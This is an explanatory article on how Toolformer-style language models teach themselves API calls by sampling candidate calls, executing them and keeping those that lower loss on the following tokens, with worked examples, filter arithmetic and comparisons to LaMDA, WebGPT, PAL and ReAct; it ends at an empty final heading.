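# How language models bootstrap tool use by filtering their own API calls

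## What it means for a model to teach itself tool calls

A language model is a program that continues text. It assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, appends a likely one, and repeats. Many models can also write a request to another program, such as a calculator or a search engine, and continue once the reply arrives. One way to train a model to do this is to have it produce its own training examples. The model writes requests into ordinary text, a computer runs them, a test discards the ones that do not help, and the model trains on the rest. *Toolformer* (Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known version of this method. It used GPT-J, a freely available model with 6.7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model).

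### Predicting text and calling a tool

Models read and write in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. During training, the model processes text that people wrote and, at each position, assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens. The training program then adjusts the model's parameters to raise the probability of the actual next token. The loss at a position is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave that token, so a lower loss means better prediction. With natural logarithms, a probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of 4.61. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the average loss over a text's tokens. A perplexity of 10 means that the model predicted about as well as if it had given each of ten possible tokens an equal probability.

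A trained model can take on a new task through prompting or fine-tuning. In prompting, the user describes the task in the text that the model is to continue. Few-shot prompting also includes some solved examples, usually a number in the low single digits, and leaves the model unchanged, as Gao, Madaan and colleagues (2022) explain in *PAL*. Zero-shot prompting includes no examples. Fine-tuning takes more work. It continues the model's training on a smaller, chosen dataset, which changes the parameters, so the new behaviour no longer depends on examples in the prompt.

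A tool, in the definition of Mialon, Dessì and colleagues (2023), in *Augmented Language Models*, is an external module whose output enters the text that the model is working from. The model requests it through a tool call (or API call), which is itself just text. Schick and colleagues illustrate this with a sentence about 1,400 participants in a test, of whom some passed:

400 (or [Calculator(400 / 1400) → 0.29] 29%)

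The square brackets enclose the call. "Calculator" names the program, "400 / 1400" is the input, and the arrow separates the request from the reply. In use, the finished model writes everything up to and including the arrow. The surrounding software then pauses the model, sends the division to a calculator, and inserts 0.29 and the closing bracket. The model then continues with "29%".

The method relies on two features of this example. First, the call is text, so ordinary next-token training can teach it without changing the model's architecture. Second, the call makes the next tokens easier to predict. To predict "29%" without it, the model has to do a division internally, but when 0.29 comes just before, the model only has to rewrite a decimal as a percentage. The loss on those tokens should therefore fall, and anyone with the original sentence can measure whether it does.

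### Tool use before 2023

Language models in 2022 needed help with arithmetic. Gao and colleagues took GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and replaced one number in each question with a random integer of up to seven digits. When its prompt showed worked reasoning steps, Codex, an OpenAI model trained on program code, solved 65.6% of the original problems but only 23.1% of the altered ones (this figure is from the paper's table; the running text has 20.1%). The researchers compared the model's written reasoning for 25 questions in both versions and found it nearly identical in 16 cases. So the errors were mostly in the arithmetic rather than in the choice of steps, and a calculator can fix arithmetic errors.

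Zero-shot results were worse still. In tests by Schick and colleagues, the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 got 14.0% on ASDiv, a collection of word problems. That figure probably understates what models of the time could do with arithmetic, because Codex reached 74.0% on ASDiv with a few examples in its prompt and no reasoning steps, although the two teams scored answers differently. GPT-3 did even worse on dates, scoring 0.8% on questions such as which weekday it was 30 days ago. Prompt engineering or a larger model would not have helped much there, because the answer depends on today's date, which the model had not been given.

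The same goes for facts that change. Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues (2022) give the age of the tennis player Rafael Nadal as an example in *LaMDA*, their paper on a Google dialogue model. A model can memorise the age in its training text, but that number goes out of date. Retraining often enough to keep up seemed impractical to them because a user may ask about anything.

The LaMDA team's remedy was to have people show the model how to look things up. Crowdworkers talked with LaMDA or read its earlier conversations and decided whether each statement needed checking. If one did, the worker typed queries into a toolset with a calculator, a translator and a search system, then rewrote the statement to fit the results. In the paper's example, the draft gives Nadal's age as 31, and the worker corrects it to 35 after a search. The team collected 40,000 dialogue turns this way, plus 9,000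 turns with labels for whether a query or a rewrite was correct, and fine-tuned LaMDA to imitate the workers.

OpenAI's *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) had taken a similar approach a little earlier. It gave a model a text-only web browser in which it could search, follow links and quote passages. Nakano and colleagues reasoned that a model trained only on natural language could not operate the browser because it had never seen the format of a valid command. They therefore recorded about 6,000 demonstrations of people answering questions with the browser, and gathered about 21,500 judgements in which people chose the better of two model answers. Human judges preferred the resulting system's answers to those of the human demonstrators 56% of the time. But a new tool with new commands would presumably have required more demonstrations.

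Prompting avoided that expense. In PAL, Gao and colleagues had the model write a short Python program as its reasoning and left the calculation to a Python interpreter. Each benchmark had a fixed prompt, usually with three to six examples. With the interpreter, Codex solved 72.0% of the original GSM8K problems and 61.2% when the numbers were replaced with larger ones, so offloading arithmetic worked. The model did not have to learn whether a given text called for a program, because the people who wrote the prompt had already decided that.

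In *ReAct*, Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022) prompted the model with examples that alternated written reasoning with actions, such as a Wikipedia search, and the results of those actions. They wrote six examples by hand for HotpotQA, a set of questions that need facts from several Wikipedia passages, and three for FEVER, where the task is to check a claim. Compared with prompts that showed only reasoning, ReAct raised accuracy on FEVER from 56.3% to 60.9% but lowered it on HotpotQA from 29.4% to 27.4%. Searches that returned nothing useful accounted for 23% of the HotpotQA failures that the team examined.

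It is also unclear what such prompts teach. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) tested ReAct on planning tasks, including a text game set in a household, and attributed its performance to the close resemblance between the examples in the prompt and the problem at hand. Even trivial changes to the examples, such as substituting synonyms, made it perform worse. This suggests that a handful of examples can teach a narrower skill than intended, but the study did not cover PAL or the question-answering tasks, so it does not show that prompted tool use has this weakness in general.

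### Propose, execute, test, fine-tune

Bootstrapping tries to get the lasting effect of fine-tuning from about as many handwritten examples as a prompt needs. Suppose the text is the sentence about the 1,400 participants, without any call in it. The procedure has four steps:

1. Propose. A few-shot prompt shows the model what calculator calls look like, and the model writes candidate calls into the text. After "400 (or" it might propose 400 / 1400, and also 1400 − 400.
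2. Execute. A program runs both candidates and gets 0.29 and 1000.
3. Test. A fixed rule checks whether each result was of any use. The result 0.29 makes the following "29%" easier to predict. The result 1000 presumably does not, and that call is dropped.
4. Fine-tune. The surviving call and its result go into the sentence at the place where the model proposed them, and the model trains on a large number of texts prepared in this way.

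The prompt can then be discarded, since it was needed only to generate candidate calls. Many of these are poor, and the test selects the ones usable as training data. People still pick the tools, write the few examples and set the rule, so "teaching itself" somewhat overstates the model's role. The model takes over the annotation, for which LaMDA and WebGPT needed thousands of human examples.

Self-training, or bootstrapping, means training a model on a selection of its own outputs, and it is much older than language models of this kind. In 1995, Yarowsky used it in *Unsupervised Word Sense Disambiguation Rivaling Supervised Methods* to tell apart the meanings of ambiguous words. One of them was "plant", which can mean a living thing or a factory. Yarowsky had 7,538 unlabelled occurrences of the word. He chose a seed word for each sense, "life" for the living thing and "manufacturing" for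 the factory, and labelled only the occurrences that had one of these nearby. This labelled 82 occurrences as living things and 106 as factories, and left 98% unlabelled.

A simple classifier trained on those 188 examples picked up further clues, such as "animal" nearby for the living sense and "equipment" for the factory. Yarowsky ran the classifier over all the occurrences, added those it labelled with a probability above a threshold to the training set, trained it again, and repeated this until the set stopped changing. Over twelve ambiguous words, the method averaged 96.5% accuracy, compared with 96.1% for the same type of classifier trained on hand-labelled examples. However, the 96.5% relied on an extra rule that the hand-trained classifier did not use, which was that a word tends to keep one meaning throughout a document. Without that rule, the method averaged 95.5%, less than one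 percentage point below the hand-trained classifier, and a few seed words had replaced nearly all of the labelling work.

Yarowsky also warned that a misleading clue learned early can become entrenched, because it leads the classifier to mislabel more examples, which then make the clue look reliable. His procedure removed examples whose probability later fell below the threshold, and he varied the threshold at random to help remove the remaining errors. He needed these safeguards because little besides the classifier's own confidence determined what went into its training data.

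Self-made tool calls start from a somewhat better position because the calculator's result and the standard for judging the call both come from outside the model. That standard is either the text a person actually wrote next or the known answer to a question. If a call doesn't make the next words easier to predict, the model's confidence in it doesn't help it pass the filter. This protection is partial because the model still generates the candidate calls, and the filter can't select a useful call that the model never wrote.

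Yao and colleagues had already tried something close to this in the ReAct paper. Writing out reasoning and actions by hand was too laborious to do at scale, so they took 3,000 examples in which prompted ReAct had reached the correct answer and fine-tuned smaller models on them. A fine-tuned model with 8 billion parameters beat every prompting method they tried on a model with 62 billion. The fine-tuned models were smaller than the one ReAct normally ran on, so this was closer to a large model teaching small ones than to self-training. But the rule of keeping examples that end in a correct answer reappears in later work.

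### What Toolformer set out to do

Schick and colleagues wanted a model to learn tools without large amounts of human annotation and to keep its generality, deciding for itself when to call which tool and with what input. They thought the existing methods each failed one of these aims, because LaMDA needed too many annotations and PAL's prompts tied the tool to a particular task.

Besides the cost of annotation, Toolformer argues that "what humans find useful may be different from what a model finds useful". LaMDA's data collection shows how the two could differ. If three crowdworkers all knew a claim to be true, the team treated it as common knowledge and did not look it up. That rule depends on what three people happen to know. A model might have memorised an obscure date and gain nothing from searching for it, yet get wrong a multiplication that an annotator would think too easy to check.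 Toolformer reports no experiment comparing calls chosen by people with calls chosen by the model, so the argument rests on its plausibility, which seems to me considerable. In Toolformer, though, a call is "useful" only in the narrow sense that it helps the model predict the next few words of a text.

The fine-tuned model "decides for itself" to call a tool when it gives a high enough probability to the token that opens a call. It computes this probability at every position, as it does for any other token, and no separate component evaluates whether a call would help. The calls kept for fine-tuning appear in ordinary web text at places where they helped prediction, so the hope is that the model will open calls at similar places in new text, without a user mentioning a tool.

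The test in the third step determines which calls are kept. Toolformer uses a loss filter, which keeps a call only if its result lowers the loss on the following tokens by at least a set margin. This works on any text. TALM (Parisi, Zhao and Fiedel, 2022) uses an answer filter, which keeps a call only if the model then reaches the correct answer, so it needs tasks with known answers.

Most later training used other methods. Some uses curated trajectories, which are full records of a task, including the request, reasoning, tool calls, tool results and final answer. People or a stronger model write these records, and someone checks them before training. Other training uses reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model acts, receives a numerical reward, and is updated to make rewarded actions more likely. Nakano and colleagues had already tried RL on WebGPT, where it helped less than generating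 many answers and picking the best. The two methods are easy to combine, and *Teaching LLMs to Learn Tool Trialing and Execution through Environment Interaction* (2026) trains first on a teacher's trajectories and then with RL. Some later work still avoids human examples. *Tool-R0* (2026) uses no demonstrations and has one model invent tasks for another to solve with tools, rewarding both.

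## Writing and executing candidate calls

Schick and colleagues used a subset of CCNet, a cleaned version of the public web archive Common Crawl, as Toolformer's source text. The cleaning program, described in *CCNet* (Wenzek, Lachaux and colleagues, 2019), deletes paragraphs that recur across pages (70% of the text), sorts the pages by language, and discards any page whose language a classifier cannot identify confidently. It also keeps the remaining paragraphs of each document together, which suits Toolformer because it evaluates each call using the words that follow it.

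The archive's February 2019 snapshot alone yielded about 700 million English documents, so text was plentiful and computing time was the limit. Most pages contain nothing to calculate or translate. Schick's team therefore used rules that took little computing time to select promising pages for some of the tools before the model processed any.

### Choosing texts for each tool

A document could qualify for the calculator in three ways. It could contain three numbers within 100 tokens, one of them the result of a mathematical operation on the other two. It could contain an equals sign, or a phrase such as "total of" or "average of", followed by a number. Or it could just contain three numbers, in which case it had only a 1% chance of selection.

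The sentence about the 1,400 participants might well have been left out. Its numbers are 1400, 400 and 29, and 400 / 1400 is 0.2857. Unless the check allowed for percentages and rounding, which Schick and colleagues do not mention, the sentence would have had only the 1% chance of being kept. A rule like this favours pages with exact arithmetic over prose with rounded numbers. A looser rule lets in pages where the numbers have no useful relation. In one medical text, 85 patients (23%) reached a hospital ward alive, and the model proposed dividing 85 by 23, which gives a meaningless 3.70. Even with the rules, more than a million documents produced only a few thousand useful calculator calls.

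The calendar needed its own rule for choosing which date to return. For example, one page announces opening hours for "Friday, March 10", and the calendar can only help if it returns a date from that week in 2017. Schick and colleagues assumed that the right date was the document's creation date, which they took from the page's web address. About 18% of documents had a date there. News sites and blogs often put dates in their addresses, so the calendar examples presumably over-represent them.

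For translation, the team kept only paragraphs in which a chunk of foreign text stood between stretches of English. A classifier examined ten tokens at a time and had to be more than 80% confident that the middle chunk was not English. This rule suits the tool, which translates only into English, because a translation can help predict the next words only if they are English. But a classifier that works on ten tokens would probably miss a single foreign word in an English sentence. The Toolformer paper's own example for this tool explains the Spanish word "tortuga", so the rule may have excluded some of the most natural cases.

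The paper gives no such rules for question answering and Wikipedia search. Almost any text can contain a fact worth looking up.

### The annotation prompt

Each tool has its own few-shot prompt, with an instruction and between two and five handwritten examples. The question-answering prompt has four parts:

1. The instruction asks for calls to a question-answering API, with questions that "help you get information required to complete the text". It gives the format as [QA(question)].
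2. The first example is the sentence "Joe Biden was born in Scranton, Pennsylvania." Below it stands a copy with two calls. QA("Where was Joe Biden born?") comes just before "Scranton", and QA("In which state is Scranton?") comes just before "Pennsylvania".
3. The second example treats a sentence about Coca-Cola the same way. One call asks for the drink's other name just before "Coke", and another asks for the manufacturer just before "the Coca-Cola Company".
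4. The new text comes last, with an empty space below it for the annotated copy.

In all four example calls, the phrase right after the call answers its question. The examples contain no results because no program has run yet.

A flaw in one of these examples can spread widely because the model imitates them on every text. A calculator example in Schick and colleagues' preprint contains the expression 658,893 / 11.4%. The calculator accepts only the four basic operators, so the percent sign may have led the model to write expressions the tool could not run.

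### Choosing positions and sampling calls

The model does not write the annotated copy freely. A program supplies the copy token by token and records how likely the model was to open a call at each point. Let x₁, …, xₙ be the tokens of a text x, and let P(x) be the prompt with that text filled in. The probability of starting a call at position i is

pᵢ = p(opening bracket | P(x), x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁).

Toolformer keeps the positions where pᵢ is above a threshold, τₛ. If more than k positions qualify, it keeps the k with the highest probabilities. At each position, the program makes up to m drafts by inserting the opening bracket and having the model generate text until it produces a closing bracket. The model samples its tokens according to their probabilities, so the drafts can differ. The program discards any draft that never reaches a closing bracket.

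An ordinary square bracket marks the start of a call, which avoids adding a new symbol to the model's vocabulary. But web pages also contain brackets, for instance around footnote numbers, so pᵢ may be high at some positions only because the original text is about to open one.

Schick and colleagues show in their conference slides why several drafts per position are useful. In the text "Pittsburgh is known as the Steel City", the model opens a call after "known as" and drafts three questions: which state Pittsburgh is in, what other name the city has, and what the second city in Pennsylvania is. The tool returns "Pennsylvania", "The Steel City" and "Pittsburgh", respectively. Only the second answer matches the words that come next, so with a single draft the program could easily have missed a useful call at this position.

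By default, τₛ is 0.05 and both k and m are 5, so a text can receive at most 25 calls for a given tool, and it receives none if no position reaches 5%. The selection rules left few texts for the calculator and the translator, so Schick and colleagues used τₛ = 0, k = 20 and m = 10 for those two tools, which raises the maximum to 200 calls per text. Setting τₛ to 0 also removes the threshold, because a language model gives every token a probability above zero. Any text of at least 20 tokens therefore gets 20 positions, however unlikely they are. Under the default settings, many texts presumably receive far fewer than 25 calls, while calculator and translation texts should receive close to 200 unless many drafts lack a closing token.

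Sampling, running and testing eight times as many calls per text takes roughly eight times the work, and the added positions are the ones the model rated lower. Most of the extra calls are useless. In an interview, Schick and colleagues said that they sampled far more calls than they needed and that between 90% and 99% were completely useless, depending on the tool. In one case, the model inserted the query "Who was last time I was with?" before the word "him" in "The last time I was with him". Strict settings would have produced fewer such calls, but they would also have lost good ones. A bad call uses computing time but does no further harm if the test rejects it, so loose settings are a reasonable choice as long as the test is reliable.

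### Running the calls

The five tools in Toolformer work as follows:

| Tool | What answers the call | Example input | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering | A language model that retrieves passages before it answers | Where was the Knights of Columbus founded? | New Haven, Connecticut |
| Wikipedia search | A keyword search that returns short passages | Fishing Reel Types | A passage on spin fishing |
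| Calculator | A Python script for the four basic operations | 27 + 4 * 2 | 35 |
| Calendar | The document's date during annotation, the current date in use | None | Today is Monday, January 30, 2023. |
| Translation | A 600-million-parameter model that translates 200 languages into English | sûreté nucléaire | nuclear safety |

The tools are simple partly because GPT-J was small. Schick and colleagues said in the interview that writing Python code, for example, might have been too hard for it. They also chose tools that only fetch information. This step would otherwise be dangerous, because it runs a huge number of unchecked calls. If the tools sent emails or deleted files, the 90% to 99% of calls that are useless would do damage before the filter removed them.

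Each tool's weaknesses carry over into the data. The calculator rounds to two decimal places, so it returns 0.00 for 3 / 1400, which doesn't help with a text that gives the figure as 0.2%. It returns nothing for an invalid expression. The Wikipedia search ranks passages by the words they share with the query, so it can return a passage on the wrong subject. Even in a good passage, the model has to find the relevant part, whereas the question-answering tool returns a short answer. The model also generated calls for each tool separately, so no call could build on another's result.

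Schick and colleagues used a smaller question-answering model for annotation than at test time. Both were versions of Atlas, a model introduced in *Atlas* (2022), fine-tuned on a set of factual questions called Natural Questions. For annotation, they used Atlas-large, which has 770 million parameters according to *BTR* (2023), because they had millions of calls to run. At test time they switched to Atlas-xxl, the largest version, which has 11 billion parameters, more than GPT-J itself. With only 15 training examples, the 11-billion-parameter version matched the correct answer exactly on 38.7% of Natural Questions, while a 280-billion-parameter model had needed 450 runs per question to reach 38.4%.

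Using the smaller Atlas to build the data saved a lot of computing, but it must have answered some good questions wrongly. Filtering usually removes these questions because they look like bad calls, even though the larger Atlas might have answered them correctly. The finished model may therefore have learned to query the larger Atlas too rarely. Building the data with the larger Atlas and then giving the model the smaller one would have been worse, because the model would have learned to rely on better answers than it later received.

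### Annotating with the rest of the text in view

The annotation prompt contains the whole text, including the part after the call. When the model drafts a question after "Pittsburgh is known as", the words "the Steel City" are already in its input. The finished model will have only the words before the call, so some calls in the training data may depend on information it lacks.

The problem was obvious with the translation tool, because the model could insert a call before a foreign phrase and copy the phrase into it from later in the text. A model can't do this when it is generating the text, since the later part doesn't exist yet. Schick and colleagues removed every translation call whose input appeared after the call but not before it. Their prompt may have contributed, because the annotated copy in its third example begins with the call, before any of the Chinese text that the call translates.

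The paper describes no such check for the other tools. The calendar hardly needs one, since its calls have no input. For the calculator, a program could check that every number in the expression has already appeared in the text. That would reject 400 / 1400 if the model proposed it right after "Out of 1400 participants", but it would miss subtler cases. In a text about the temperature of Venus, the model proposed 735 / 499 after both numbers had appeared, but the text also contained "(735 / 499)" a few words later. The model may have copied the division instead of working out which numbers to divide.

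Questions and search terms are harder to check because they can paraphrase the later text. After "Pittsburgh is known as", a question about the city's steel industry would use a later word that the finished model won't have seen. The loss filter offers some protection because it also measures how well the model predicts the next words from the call without its result, so it rejects a question that helps only by giving away the answer. But a question can include a later detail and still return a helpful result, and the filter keeps that call. Training on it teaches the model to put details into a query that the preceding text doesn't support, which amounts to guessing.

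The problem also affects every call in a milder form, because the annotating model could tell from the later words that a call would be useful there. This matters less when the earlier words give a similar hint, as "is known as" does.

Toolformer does not report how many calls depended on later text, but other projects that insert lookups into documents have since had the same problem. *Pre-training Limited Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge* (2025) used OpenAI's GPT-4o to write the first lookups and suggests that some were faulty because GPT-4o could see later text. To remove them, the project measured the loss on each lookup's own words and discarded the 10% of lookups with the highest loss. The same check could work for Toolformer's questions, since a detail borrowed from later text should be hard to predict from the earlier text, but it would also discard some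 legitimate but unusual questions.

*Co-LMLM* (2026) reports the errors in a sample of 790 annotations from 25 Wikipedia articles. Of these errors, 7.4% were questions that revealed something stated later in the article, and 1.1% were questions that revealed the answer. Such leaks made up an even smaller share of all the annotations. However, that project used models built for annotation, and GPT-J with two examples in its prompt probably did worse.

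The most direct solution is to hide the later text. *Search From the Start* (2026) first chooses where to search and then generates each query from only the preceding 1,600 characters. Toolformer could have done the same with little extra computation. With the full text in the prompt, a single pass of the model gives pᵢ for every position, and only the 5 or 20 chosen positions would then need a shortened prompt. More of the resulting calls would fail the test, because the prompt would no longer show what the call should find. But any call that passed would be one the finished model could have written from the same preceding text.

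## Keeping the calls that improve prediction

After each candidate call is executed, the loss filter compares how well the model predicts the next few words of the original text with the call's result and without it.

### Three losses for each call

Suppose the model has proposed a call just before token xᵢ of a text x₁, …, xₙ. Let z be some extra text that stands in front of the whole document. The weighted loss from position i onwards is

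Lᵢ(z) = −Σ wⱼ₋ᵢ · log p(xⱼ | z, x₁, …, xⱼ₋₁), summed from j = i to j = n.

Each term is the ordinary loss on one token, multiplied by a weight w that depends on how far the token is from the call. The program computes this quantity three times, with a different z each time:

- With an empty z, it gives the loss without any call.
- With the call but no result as z, it gives the loss for an unanswered call.
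- With the call and its result as z, it gives the loss for an answered call, which the paper writes as L⁺.

L⁻ is the smaller of the no-call loss and the unanswered-call loss. The filter keeps the call if

L⁻ − L⁺ ≥ τ_f,

where τ_f is the margin by which the result has to improve the prediction. Schick and colleagues set it to 1.0 by default and to 0.5 for the calculator and the translator.

Schick and colleagues' conference slides give numbers for the Pittsburgh example. The loss on "the Steel City" is 2.5 without a call, 2.1 with the question about the city's other name but no answer, and 0.8 with both the question and the answer. The call therefore scores 2.1 − 0.8 = 1.3 and passes the filter.

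If the filter used only the no-call loss, the score would be 1.7. The difference of 0.4 comes from the wording of the question, which already hints that a nickname follows. This hint is harmless, but the annotating model has access to the later text, so it could also have generated the question "Why do people call Pittsburgh the Steel City?" That question contains the nickname, so it could lower the loss to, say, 0.9 before any tool replies. Even if the reply then lowered the loss to 0.8, the call would score only 0.1, and the filter would drop it.

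The no-call loss is also necessary because an unanswered call can make prediction worse. Suppose an odd question raises the loss from 2.5 to 3.5, and adding its result lowers the loss to 2.4. Compared with the unanswered call, the result seems to improve the loss by 1.1, but 1.0 of that only offsets the increase caused by the question. Using the smaller of the no-call and unanswered-call losses as the baseline reduces the score to 0.1.

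During scoring, z goes at the very front of the text, although the call stands in the middle of the sentence in the finished training data and on the slides. The model reads the calculator call and its result, then "Out of 1400 participants, 400 (or", and the program measures the loss on what follows. Schick and colleagues explain that the model has not yet trained on any text with calls in it, so a bracket full of tool syntax in mid-sentence would be unlike its training text and would worsen its predictions whatever the result contained.

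A result placed at the front of a long document may be hundreds of tokens away from the words it should help to predict, whereas the fine-tuned model will have it directly before them. The filter therefore probably undervalues some calls that come late in a text. This placement also requires more computation. One pass over the plain text gives the no-call loss at every position, but each candidate needs two further passes, which must start from the document's first token because everything after z depends on z. With up to 200 candidates per text for the calculator, one document could need about 400 extra passes.

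### The five tokens that count

The weights start from max(0, 1 − 0.2t), where t is the number of tokens between the call and the token being weighted. This gives 1, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2 for t = 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, and zero from t = 5 onwards. These values add up to 3, so each is divided by 3 to give weights of 0.333, 0.267, 0.2, 0.133 and 0.067, which sum to one.

Only the first five tokens after a call count, and the first two have 60% of the weight. Schick and colleagues chose these weights to keep calls close to where their information helps. If the model proposed 400 / 1400 at the beginning of the sentence about the participants, the result would still make "29%" easier to predict, but "29%" comes more than five tokens later, so that improvement would not count.

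Because the weights sum to one, the weighted loss is an average, and *e* raised to minus that average is a weighted geometric mean of the five probabilities. With natural logarithms, a margin of 1.0 therefore requires the result to multiply this mean probability by at least *e*, or about 2.7. A margin of 0.5 requires a factor of about 1.6, and a margin of 2.0 requires a factor of about 7.4.

The following example uses invented numbers. The answer is the first token after the call, and the other four tokens are easy to predict anyway.

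| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 | Token 5 | Weighted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 0.333 | 0.267 | 0.2 | 0.133 | 0.067 | |
| No call | 4.0 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.53 |
| Call without result | 3.4 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.33 |
| Call with result | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.19 |

The smaller of the two losses without a result is 1.33, so the gain is 1.13 (calculated from unrounded figures). The filter keeps this call if the margin is 1.0 but drops it if the margin is 2.0. The mean token probability rises from 27% to 82%. Nearly all the gain comes from the first token, whose probability rises from 3% with the bare call to 74% with the result.

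Suppose the model had placed the same call one token earlier. Its predictions would not change, because z is still put at the front of the text, but the weights would shift. The answer now has a weight of 0.267 instead of 0.333, so the gain falls to 0.90 and the filter drops the call. If the call is two tokens too early, the gain is 0.67. Both gains assume that the result doesn't affect the predictions for the tokens before the answer. Because a good call can fail the filter when it is slightly out of place, this helps to explain why Toolformer tries up to 20 positions per text for its rarer tools.

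The filter also rejects calls for information the model already has. Loss can't fall below zero, so a call's result can reduce it by at most L⁻. With a margin of 1.0, no call can pass if the model already gives the next five tokens a mean probability above 37%, even if the tool's reply is accurate. The filter thus applies Toolformer's claim that what is useful to people may differ from what is useful to a model.

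The possible gain from a short answer is limited in a similar way. If a model can't do the division and spreads its guesses evenly over 100 possible percentages, its loss on "29" is 4.61, assuming that "29" is a single token. A perfect calculator could remove all of that loss, but with a weight of one third, the reduction is only 1.54. The call can therefore pass a threshold of 1.0, but it can't pass 2.0 unless the neighbouring tokens also become easier to predict. With a long name, a call can reduce the loss on several tokens at once.

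### How many calls survive

The margin largely determines the size of the dataset. Schick and colleagues counted the examples with calls that remained at three settings. The percentages give the share of the examples at 0.5 that also pass the stricter margin:

| Tool | Margin 0.5 | Margin 1.0 | Margin 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia search | 207,241 | 60,974 (29%) | 13,944 (7%) |
| Calendar | 61,811 | 20,587 (33%) | 3,007 (5%) |
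| Question answering | 51,987 | 18,526 (36%) | 5,135 (10%) |
| Calculator | 3,680 | 994 (27%) | 138 (4%) |
| Translation | 3,156 | 1,034 (33%) | 229 (7%) |

The calculator loses the largest share of its examples at both steps. The ceiling on short numerical answers may be part of the reason.

Calculator examples were scarce at every setting. Fewer than four in a thousand of the million or more documents processed yielded a useful calculation. Schick and colleagues call the method very sample-inefficient for such tools. They suggest repeating the procedure, with the trained model proposing the next round of calls, but did not try this in the paper.

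Toolformer lowered the margin from the default of 1.0 to 0.5 for the calculator and translator. This raised the number of calculator examples from 994 to 3,680 and the number of translation examples from 1,034 to 3,156. So about 73% of the calculator examples and 67% of the translation examples in the training data would have failed the threshold used for the other three tools. The decision is understandable given how few examples there were at 1.0, but it means the dataset applies two different standards for what counts as a useful call.

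### Ten scored calls

It is hard to judge the quality of the calls from counts alone, but the paper also lists ten calls with their scores and whether Schick and colleagues judged each one intuitively useful. The last column below shows the result of applying the margin that Toolformer used for each call's tool.

| Call, and the words that follow it | Score | Judged useful | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|
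| Search for the Flodden war memorial, before "Sir Richard Assheton" | 5.49 | Yes | Yes |
| Calendar, before "March 10" | 2.11 | Yes | Yes |
| Question about the length of the Nile, before "6,853 kilometers" | 2.08 | Yes | Yes |
| 735 / 499, before "1.47" | 1.59 | Yes | Yes |
| Search for "Fast train success", before "Don't wait weeks" | 0.92 | No | No |
| Translation of a Portuguese heading about schools in Jersey, before an English sentence on the subject | 0.70 | Yes | Yes |
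| Calendar, before "Easter Egg Hunt" | 0.33 | Yes | No |
| 85 / 23, before "65%" | −0.02 | No | No |
| Calendar, before "Disneyland fiasco" | −0.41 | No | No |
| Question "Who was last time I was with?", before "him" | −1.23 | No | No |

The question about the Nile shows the method at its best. The tool returns "6,853 km", the text continues with the same figure, and the mean probability of the next five tokens rises eightfold. The filter can also catch errors that the calculator cannot, as when a call divides 85 by 23. The arithmetic is correct, but the quotient is meaningless. The score is close to zero because 3.70 doesn't help predict "65%".

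A negative score means that the result made prediction worse. For example, the question about the last time returned "The Last Time", and the mean probability of the actual continuation fell to less than a third of what it had been.

With the margins Toolformer used, the filter agrees with the human judgement in nine of the ten cases. The exception is the calendar call before "Easter Egg Hunt", where a date in April makes Easter somewhat more likely, but not by enough to meet the margin. The ten cases are illustrations rather than a random sample, so they can't be used to estimate an error rate, and the people who built the filter also made the judgements.

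Schick and colleagues single out the "Fast train" search as an exception because it lowers the loss without providing any relevant information. The page invites readers to catch the fast train to success, but the search engine, which matches words, returned a passage about a pop single called "Fast Train" and its place in the Canadian charts. The call lowers the loss by 0.92, just short of the 1.0 margin for Wikipedia search, so it would not have reached the training data. It would have passed at the calculator's margin of 0.5. The stricter margin must have kept out many borderline calls, good and bad, since 146,267 Wikipedia search examples lie between the two.

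### Why an irrelevant result can score well

Research on RETRO, a language model that retrieves passages from a text collection and uses them while it predicts, suggests one reason. *On the Generalization Ability of Retrieval-Enhanced Transformers* (2023) measured the loss on each token with and without retrieval, much as Toolformer compares losses with and without an API result. It then grouped the tokens by how many consecutive tokens the text shared with the retrieved passage. Retrieval lowered the loss on balance even where the overlap was very small, and a few shared tokens seemed to be enough for a large reduction.

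RETRO's improvement in perplexity also correlated more strongly with how many words the retrieved passage shared with the text than with how similar the two were in meaning. *Surface-Based Retrieval Reduces Perplexity of Retrieval-Augmented Language Models* (2023) reports correlations of 0.494 and 0.415 for the number of shared words and word fragments, and 0.328 and 0.134 for similarity in meaning.

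RETRO trained with retrieved passages from the start and GPT-J did not, so RETRO's numbers may not apply to GPT-J, though the mechanism is likely to be similar. Much of the Flodden search's score of 5.49 probably comes from the name "Sir Richard Assheton", which appears in both the passage and the text. That is a good reason to keep the search, because a search should help the model copy the right name. But the loss filter can't distinguish a passage that answers the question from one on another subject that contains the same name.

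Overlap does not explain the "Fast train" search, however, because the chart passage shares almost no words with "Don't wait weeks and". Another explanation seems more likely, although nobody has tested it. The text before the call is a website's navigation line ("You are here: Home / Featured"), after which a model might well expect more menu items. A paragraph of ordinary prose at the front may make an ordinary sentence more likely to follow. The unanswered call doesn't control for this, because it contains only a three-word search query.

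To test whether a result's content improves prediction, the program could replace the result with a random passage of similar length and compute the loss again. If the random passage helped about as much, the content of the real result could not be the reason. Toolformer has no such check, which would add another pass per candidate. The check would matter most for Wikipedia search, whose results are the longest and which produced more examples than the other four tools combined.

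Schick and colleagues argue instead that some irrelevant results among the surviving calls can be useful because they stop the fine-tuned model from blindly following every result. This seems plausible. If every result in the training data supplied the next words, the model would learn to copy whatever a tool returned, and real tools often return nonsense. Training on a few irrelevant passages might teach it to ignore them and continue the sentence.

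But the paper does not compare datasets with more and less noise, and the argument leaves out two things. First, fine-tuning on a useless call also teaches the model to make that call, so any caution it learns about results comes with worse habits about when to call a tool. Second, the filter removes most plausible but wrong answers, such as a wrong length for the Nile, because they usually make the true continuation less likely. The noise that remains is mostly irrelevant material that did not hurt prediction. The model therefore sees very few cases in which a tool gives a direct but false answer, which is when distrust would be most valuable.

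### Prediction, truth and cost

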